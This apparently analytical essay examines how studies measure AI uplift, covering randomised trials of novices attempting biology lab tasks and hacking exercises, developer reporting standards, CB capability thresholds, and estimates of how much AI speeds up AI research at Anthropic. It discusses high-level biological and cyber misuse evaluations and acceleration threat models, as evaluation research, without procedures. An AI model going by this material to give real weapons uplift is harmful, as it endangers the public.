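| Result with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio of the two rates | About 3.5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of about 18%, or 3.6 times the original 5%. The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities differ much more when success is common. In Hong's trial, 55% of the control group and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, so the success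 rate was 1.25 times as high with AI, while the odds ratio was about 1.8.

Zhang's study relied less on random assignment than Hong's to decide who got AI. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each in a randomly assigned condition. Some participants had already worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at prompting than ordinary novices.

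Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use an LLM, so this result does not show that AI gave the novices an expert's ability.

Hong and colleagues recruited people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who tested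 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the control group's rate was 6.6%. With that baseline, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

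AI looked more helpful on intermediate outcomes than on the final one. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than people without it, and a larger share of them succeeded at each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. The gain in cell culture success had a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. The evidence for a gain would be weaker on a two-sided test.

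Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, fitting a model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval is also compatible with AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed.

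### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. Even with a chatbot's answer, someone still has to handle cells without contaminating them. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for molecular cloning, even though that task seems better suited to a chatbot because it depends more on choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents. On this task at least, bad advice was an obstacle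 as well as poor manual skill. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to get them right.

Differences between the AI models explain little, because both studies used systems from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks differed much more. For one of Zhang's eight benchmarks, participants were given the main scientific paper they needed and had to work from it. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, so the benefit of AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helps people find the right source, and that giving them the source removes this advantage. In Hong's trial, participants had eight weeks to search for instructions and videos, so the control group may have caught up by finding the right sources without AI.

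Low power accounts for part of the gap. The upper end of Hong's interval, a ratio of 2.62, would mean a success rate of about 17% with AI and an odds ratio of about 3. That odds ratio is just inside Zhang's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Hong's trial therefore can't rule out an effect near the low end of Zhang's interval, but it makes a fourfold increase in the odds unlikely.

Participants may also have used the AI badly. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the people using them, scoring 0.605 on one benchmark while the people scored 0.422. In Hong's, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, but this is weak evidence because those who are struggling may ask more questions. Since people used AI imperfectly in both studies, poor use can explain the difference between them only if it hurts performance more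 in a laboratory than on a quiz. It might, because someone answering a quiz can copy a good answer without understanding it.

The tasks seem the most likely reason for the difference, followed by low statistical power. Researchers could test this by having the same participants take a quiz and write a plan before they start laboratory work, then checking whether the people whose plans improved most with AI also did better in the laboratory.

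### Which way each measure errs

Measuring uplift by written plans overstates the absolute gain, because many people with a workable plan can't carry it out, but it doesn't always overstate the ratio between success rates with and without AI. Suppose 20% of people can write a workable plan without AI and 60% can with it, and 5% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. Success rises from 1% to 3%. The gain is 2 percentage points instead of 40, but AI still triples the success rate.

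The ratio shrinks if people who can plan only with AI's help are worse at practical work than those who can plan unaided. If only 1% of these extra planners can carry out their plans, success rises from 1% to 1.4%. This seems plausible for novices, who may not understand a plan well enough to tell what has gone wrong. A study that grades only plans can't show whether the extra planners are worse at carrying them out.

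Other measures tend to miss real gains. An all-or-nothing endpoint that few people reach can hide a substantial benefit, as it may have done in Hong's trial. Small improvements at individual steps can also add up. If a procedure has five steps and AI raises the chance of passing each from 60% to 72%, the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 19%, but a small study could easily find no significant effect on any one step. Hong's pooled model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, slightly below the figure for a typical task. That doesn't suggest such compounding, but the interval of 0.69 to 2.35 is easily wide enough to allow it.

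Time on task can mislead in either direction. Suppose people without AI give up on a hard exercise after 20 minutes, while those with AI keep going for 50 and get further. Measuring minutes per attempt would make AI appear to slow people down. Longer attempts might be a bad sign in office work, but an attacker who persists is more dangerous than one who gives up. Misuse studies should therefore record when people quit and how far they got, and treat persistence as a possible effect of AI.

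A measure that overstates uplift can still help rule out danger. If nobody can write a workable plan even with AI, success in the laboratory is also less likely. This inference can fail, because people in a laboratory can find and correct mistakes in their plan, but it is safer than inferring from a good plan that someone could build a working weapon.

### Hacking exercises

Researchers can get closer to the target outcome in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can build an isolated copy of a network and let participants break into it. They can't easily copy the rest of the situation, such as defenders who notice and respond. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner running a cyber study who named the realism of its laboratory environments as a major worry. The interviewee asked "who cares about the uplift that's given?" if the exercise isn't realistic.

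The same researcher found that a publicly available model began refusing more requests while the team was designing the experiment, apparently after an unannounced update. If that happened halfway through a trial, the measured uplift would be an average over two systems and would understate what people could do with the original version or with a model that has no safeguards.

In a study of hacking exercises published in 2024, Meta timed each phase of the work. Timing phases separately can show where AI helps, but the average times can be misleading if the two groups complete different phases. Suppose everyone finishes the first phase in 30 minutes, and only the people with AI finish the second, which takes them 60. The average time per completed phase is 30 minutes without AI and 45 with it, even though AI doubled the number of phases people completed. A fair comparison has to cover the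 same phases for both groups and include people who never finish them.

AI agents complicate the measurement, as a more recent case study shows. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience through "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. The student used a framework that automates and coordinates parts of an attack, and tried to approach the results of competitors in a national contest. The study can't estimate uplift because it had one participant and no control group, but its reflections on how the student learned and came to depend on the tool could help someone design a trial.

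When an agent completes most of a task, success also shows little about the person using it. A trial could add a third condition in which the agent works alone. If the agent does as well without a human, the study has measured the agent's ability, and the number of people with access to the agent may matter more than their skill.

### Description or hypothesis tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, argues against designing such studies around statistical significance. Ten employees without laboratory experience each had up to two attempts to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had internet access, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

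| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days' work on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

With five people in each group, all of these differences could easily be due to chance. The table is more useful for showing how much the result depends on which outcome is measured. A researcher who recorded only first attempts would report that AI tripled the success rate. One person in each group completed every step but produced no detectable protein, so even a count of completed steps can overstate success in the proxy task.

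The Los Alamos researchers give three main reasons to prefer description to formal tests. First, people vary so much in aptitude and motivation that a single average effect means little. Second, the outcomes are too hard to measure for formal tests. Third, decision-makers don't currently need one yes-or-no answer, so a detailed record of where people go wrong is more useful than a p-value. In an early version of the study, for instance, a model that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. A trial that recorded only success or failure would not have revealed this.

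These are good reasons to collect detailed observations, but weaker reasons to avoid hypothesis tests. Random assignment and a large sample are meant to deal with variation between people. Developers also do make yes-or-no decisions when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. A descriptive study that finds AI giving bad advice about equipment can't show whether the good advice outweighed the bad.

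The pilot's suggested rule for sample size could also miss rare successes. The rule sets the size of the AI group by dividing one by the chance that a determined attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group has 100 people, which is meant to be enough to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%. A 95% chance requires about 300 people.

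Pilots are most valuable for setting the difficulty of a later trial. The Los Alamos researchers want tasks that very few people can do without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. Hong's core sequence met that condition, but the trial had trouble because hardly anyone in either group finished. A better task would be one that few people can complete unaided but more could complete with a useful assistant. Finding such a task requires trying it on people. Hong and colleagues misjudged the difficulty even after running pilot tests and consulting experts, so they recommend larger pilots or longer trials. It would also help to split a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, as the Los Alamos researchers advise, because everyone would then supply data on the later stages.

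### A rule for when uplift is "material"

Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, tried to define in advance what would count as a worrying result. Their threshold-exceedance framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons sets out who counts as a non-expert, what a plan has to cover, and how much better plans must be with AI before the uplift counts as material.

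The study tested this design on a pre-release model with 527 participants, who were divided, randomly or otherwise, into three groups with similar previous experience of LLMs. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Another planned without AI throughout, and the third planned with AI from the start. The design separates "generative" uplift, the benefit of AI in writing a new plan, from "revisionist" uplift, its benefit in improving an existing one. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI scored each stage.

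Under the framework, uplift is material if at least one measure improves by 10% or more of its range and the improvement is statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. The generative and revisionist comparisons must both pass, and only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues say that the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds.

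Fixing the rule beforehand stops a company from explaining away an unwelcome result, but this rule makes uplift hard to find. In the biological study, 49 people planned with AI from the start and 90 without it. A single test on groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the correction covers 30 measures, the difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations. Requiring both comparisons to succeed makes a miss even more likely. If each had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would succeed only 36% of the time. A model could also help people write new plans without helping them revise old ones, and under the rule that would count as no material uplift.

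Two of the study's three supporting criteria show how poorly an easy measure can track uplift. Experts rated 69% of AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of radiological ones as containing expert-level instruction, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Expert-level content may add little if people can find it online. Another criterion checked whether a conversation included at least one instructional word, such as "steps", and one scientific word, such as "gram". Between 96% and 98% of conversations passed in every domain, so this criterion can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

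Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the plans. The scores for likely success are therefore experts' predictions, and the experts may all overestimate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't judge this evidence because developers publish so little about it. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that model reports don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

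McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. It asks developers to describe:

- the threat that a test relates to, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
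- how they built and graded the test, including how well graders agreed
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get the best out of it
- the results, their uncertainty and the human performance they are compared with
- what would show their conclusion to be wrong, who disagreed with it, and how long they had to interpret the results before release

Publishing some of these details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Like the medical checklist for surrogate outcomes, the standard covers the reporting of a study, not its quality.

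Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates why developers should say beforehand what would rule out a danger. The company compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, by asking a small number of novices to write a plan that experts scored on 14 indicators. Reflection discloses that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, that the results were not statistically significant and that one participant was a large outlier. It then concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

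That conclusion doesn't follow, because a comparison between two AI models can show whether one is more helpful than the other, but not whether either is more helpful than an internet search. A sample too small to establish a difference also can't rule one out. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials could provide better evidence if they include a group without AI.

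### How a capability threshold uses the evidence

The same result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on where a policy puts the burden of proof. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of completing Hong's core sequence. The trial gives no reason to add them under a rule that requires statistically significant evidence of uplift, but the developer must add them under a rule that requires safeguards unless the evidence rules out a doubling, because the interval extends to a ratio of 2.62.

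Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for them, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model. The plan-writing trial was one of several tests behind that decision. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out the risk is a sensible way to use a noisy surrogate that probably overstates the danger, provided that unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones.

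By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model would cross CB-2 if it could help even well-resourced expert teams create weapons more catastrophic than any in history.

The system card for Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2* of the unofficial summary gives the average number of critical failures in the virology protocols that people wrote with each model's help: 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, a difference of about one failure may be noise, and Mythos Preview's improvement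 over Opus 4.6 is only 2.3.

Counting failures also ignores how serious each one is and how hard it is to find. Ten small errors that an expert would notice may matter less than one that nobody can find, and a protocol with one unfixed critical failure is no more usable than a protocol with five. The count is better for tracking progress between models than for deciding whether a plan would work.

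In the scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. *CB Threat Models* cites this result, along with several expert judgments, as grounds for deciding that the model had not crossed CB-2. Experts judged, for example, that the model tended to over-engineer its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Written plans are best suited to ruling out danger, which is how they are used here, but the trial was small. A few dozen good plans among thousands of attempts could be enough for a disaster, and a small study would probably not include one.

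In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also believes that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, so in its view a model can provide significant uplift and still fall below CB-2. No single score determines the classification, so it is important for outsiders to see the evidence and the disagreements about it.

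Laboratory trials could make these judgments firmer, but they take longer than companies usually wait before a release. In a post about lessons from Hong's trial, METR (2026) reports that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to every model. After enough trials, researchers might be able to estimate a surrogate threshold effect, which is how large a gain on a quiz or written plan must be to reliably predict a gain in the laboratory.

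Until then, companies would be releasing models based on surrogates that nobody has validated. METR accepts this where the risk between trials is tolerable and the developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer can't do that after publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the original model.

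## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress, companies and governments have less time to prepare for each new capability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research and development (R&D) compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. The target outcome is therefore how fast AI improves compared with how fast it would improve without AI's help.

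### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety framework sets thresholds for automated R&D. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

The word "attributable" makes this threshold hard to apply. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20. The company has also hired more researchers, and without AI its models would improve by 12 points a year. The pace has doubled, but AI has multiplied it by only 20/12, or about 1.7. That 1.7 is the uplift, and test scores are not enough to calculate it, as they are for the doubling, because nobody can observe the figure of 12.

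### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic has published an unusual number of stand-in measures. Most of those below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the share of work that Claude leads comes from a September post described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Measure | Figure in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Over 80% (May) | Lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
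| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level (April to June) | Lines merged per day |
| Staff estimates | 4 times (March) | Employees' own view of how much more they produce with AI |
| Training-code task | About 52 times (April) | How much faster a small training program runs after Claude rewrites it |
| Work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August) | R&D that Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
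| Time horizon | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time |

The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure how fast research is going. It could be 80% even if engineers merged no more code than before. In the first two rows, code that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude makes up as much as a fifth of a total that has grown eightfold, so there could be up to 1.6 times as much of it as engineers merged altogether in 2024. Engineers probably aren't typing more by hand than they used to. Anthropic explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

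The fourfold estimate is the median answer from 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The restriction to those projects is meant to exclude tasks people do only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's developer trials showed how badly people judge their own speed-up.

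The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. A few very high answers can raise an average substantially. If eight people answer 4 and two answer 44, the average is 12.

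In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and question framing.

In the training-code task, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. If the original program takes an hour, the researcher's version takes 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's takes just over one. Mythos Preview's version is 13 times as fast as the researcher's, but it saves only about 14 more minutes (59 instead of 45). Anthropic warns that the result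 depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't show how much Claude would speed up real training. The result is more useful for comparing models on the same test.

The 26% figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 for work without AI to AL5 for work that AI does autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal documents, and found that less than 1% was at AL4 in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above by August, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

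The time horizon measures what AI can do alone, not uplift, but researchers can compare its trend with earlier progress. Anthropic reports that the horizon now doubles about every four months, down from about every seven. On a logarithmic scale, that is 7/4, or 1.75, times the old pace. The figure describes AI models in general rather than Anthropic's, and it doesn't show how much of the change AI caused. METR's existing tasks also can't measure the newest models well, since Mythos Preview was already near the upper end of their range.

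### An outside estimate of the pace

In November 2026, METR, an outside group, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, rather than a stand-in measure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and on interviews with Anthropic staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

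METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

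That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thinks most of them fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because two growth rates are comparable only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. If points have become easier to gain, scores can rise twice as fast without research going twice as fast.

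The choice of comparison also affects the estimate, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If scores rose by 9 points a year in that period and now rise by 18, the pace has doubled, but if the normal rate is 12 points, the current pace is only 50% above normal.

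The index is also a stand-in measure. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on open-ended work. A company's benchmark scores could pass a threshold for doubled progress while its models improved more slowly at choosing research questions or judging results.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and the other 20% of the increase would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. On this calculation, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it. Adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace instead gives 1.8, and the total would have to reach only 2.25 times the old pace for AI's contribution to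 count as a doubling. Anyone who sets a threshold should state which calculation it uses.

#### Just under two, or roughly two

Anthropic's own estimates have stayed below the threshold, sometimes only narrowly. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

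The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The post also notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Outsiders may therefore see an acceleration months after the company could have measured it.

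METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the later assessment as evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out, so the answer depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did in the studies of biological misuse.

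### Why the figures can all be true

A 52-fold gain on one task is compatible with a much smaller gain in research because most work consists of many tasks. If a task used to take a share p of the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes it k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part took. If the training-code result applied to half of all research time, research would go 1.96 times as fast. If it applied to a tenth, the gain would be only 11%. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, the gain would be 35%, provided everything else stayed the same. These calculations assume that people do one thing after another and can't switch to different work. The weak-link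 model of software production also implies that the slowest stage limits the whole process.

Computing power is another limit. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as one that helps a company as much as having its employees run five times faster. It warns that this doesn't make research five times faster, because it speeds up only the labour. Suppose

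pace of progress = labour^0.3 × computing power^0.7.

With an exponent of 0.3 and the same computing power, a twelvefold increase in labour raises the pace by a factor of 2.1. That exponent would reconcile the October staff poll with METR's estimate, but this isn't evidence that 0.3 is right, since a suitable exponent could reconcile almost any poll result with almost any pace.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This may not speed up progress if computing power is the bottleneck. For example, if an experiment takes two days to program and five days to run on computers that are always busy, cutting the programming to two hours doesn't increase the number of experiments researchers can run. It does give them more ready-to-run ideas to choose from, which helps if they can tell the good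 ones from the bad.

Anthropic says human review has also become a bottleneck. If an engineer's daily code once took a colleague an hour to review, eight times as much would take the whole working day. Claude now reviews every proposed change at Anthropic before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

Some of the extra work done with AI is also worth less than the work that was already being done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting those four years as time saved measures uplift on new tasks. That probably overstates the gain in value here, because nobody had been willing to spend that long on these errors before.

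This kind of substitution can also change the share of work that AI leads. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, one of which AI leads, and counts each task equally. Staff then add 34 small tasks that are worth doing only because AI can lead them. AI's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 tasks), although people still do the original 99 as before. An index that weighted tasks by their value, or by the time they took before AI, would show a smaller change.

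### When someone has to accept the research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

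An intervention rate doesn't measure how much human labour remains. If someone spends 20 minutes correcting an agent during a task that would take a person six hours, AI removes 94% of the labour. If the correction takes three hours, AI removes half. The intervention rate also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out the time people spend on attempts that fail.

Agents look most capable when the measure of success is fixed in advance. In a project Anthropic published in April, Claude agents tried to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

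share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct answers − weak supervisor's result).

In a week, two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, these recoveries would mean scores of about 65% and 79%. But the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

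In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to the target outcome. They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers whose authors could judge the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A study that counted only finished experiments would have recorded a success. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since authors who accepted half of all such papers would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time.

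Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research project. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen an unproductive next step, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would win about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common they are, so these figures don't show whether Claude would choose better than the researcher over a whole project.

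### Exaggeration or early warning

This evidence can be read as showing that input and activity measures exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. Engineers merge eight times as much code and staff believe they are 12 times as productive, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast as before. Even that estimate may be too high, and AI didn't cause all of the speedup. On this reading, a threshold based on code or staff opinion would make a company add costly safeguards long before they were needed, and the company would learn to ignore later warnings.

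The other reading is that input measures are early signals, and that waiting for the pace of progress to confirm them takes too long. Measuring a change in pace requires a series of new models. Suppose the scores of a company's models used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20. The company finishes a model every two months, and each scores about 3 points above or below the trend. Analysts who calculate the new trend from the new models alone need seven of them, spanning a year, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they know exactly when the pace changed and the score at that point, they need eight months. Distinguishing a doubling of the pace from a 50% increase takes 14 to 20 months.

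METR's assessment fits this example fairly well. It appeared 13 months after its baseline date, and its interval is still too wide to tell whether the pace is above or below two.

A delay of that length would matter most if each speedup in research leads to another. If every doubling of research speed requires the same amount of progress, and the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. The second doubling could be over before anyone had good evidence of the first. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, they all take a year, and if it requires more than that, each takes longer than the last. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in that conclusion.

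Anthropic's record gives some support to the second reading. AI's share of code rose from low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% by May 2026, and the company's models began to improve faster during that period. People who dismissed the input measures seem to have underestimated the acceleration. According to the blog thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But the input measures were little help in predicting how large the acceleration would be. METR also thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. Evidence from one company over one period can't show that a rise in AI-written code reliably leads to faster progress.

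Input measures are therefore better for deciding when to look more closely than for deciding whether the pace of research has doubled. If AI leads 1% of the work and staff report hardly any benefit, AI is unlikely to have doubled the pace, although it could have done so through a few valuable ideas. If those measures rise sharply, a company could immediately start more expensive measurements and prepare safeguards, without claiming that research is already twice as fast. The company would save months if the alarm is real, and would lose much less than it would by pausing if the alarm is false.

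### Evidence that could separate the readings

Researchers could test the early-warning argument by using this quarter's input measures to predict how fast models will improve over the next year, recording the prediction, and later comparing it with what happens. After several forecasts from several companies, they could estimate how large a rise in each measure has to be before a real acceleration is likely. A developer that didn't want to reveal its internal data could deposit its forecasts with an outside evaluator.

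Randomised experiments could show how much AI speeds up research, but many people now refuse to work without it. Researchers could instead randomly assign them the newest model or the previous one. If each of four successive models raises output by 20% over the last, output rises to 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times its original level. Multiplying the gains works only if the comparisons use the same mix of tasks, and it increases the margin of error. If the margin is about 10% for each comparison and the errors are independent, it is about 20% for all four combined.

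An experiment could also vary computing power. Teams would work for several weeks with either the newer or the older model, and either their usual allowance of computing power or three times as much. Judges who don't know which model a team used should decide which results to accept. If the newer model raised the number of accepted results by 10% with the usual allowance and by 60% with the larger one, computing power would be limiting research. Faster coding would then matter little until the company bought more chips. Good research results are rare, so a company would need many teams or many weeks to detect an effect.

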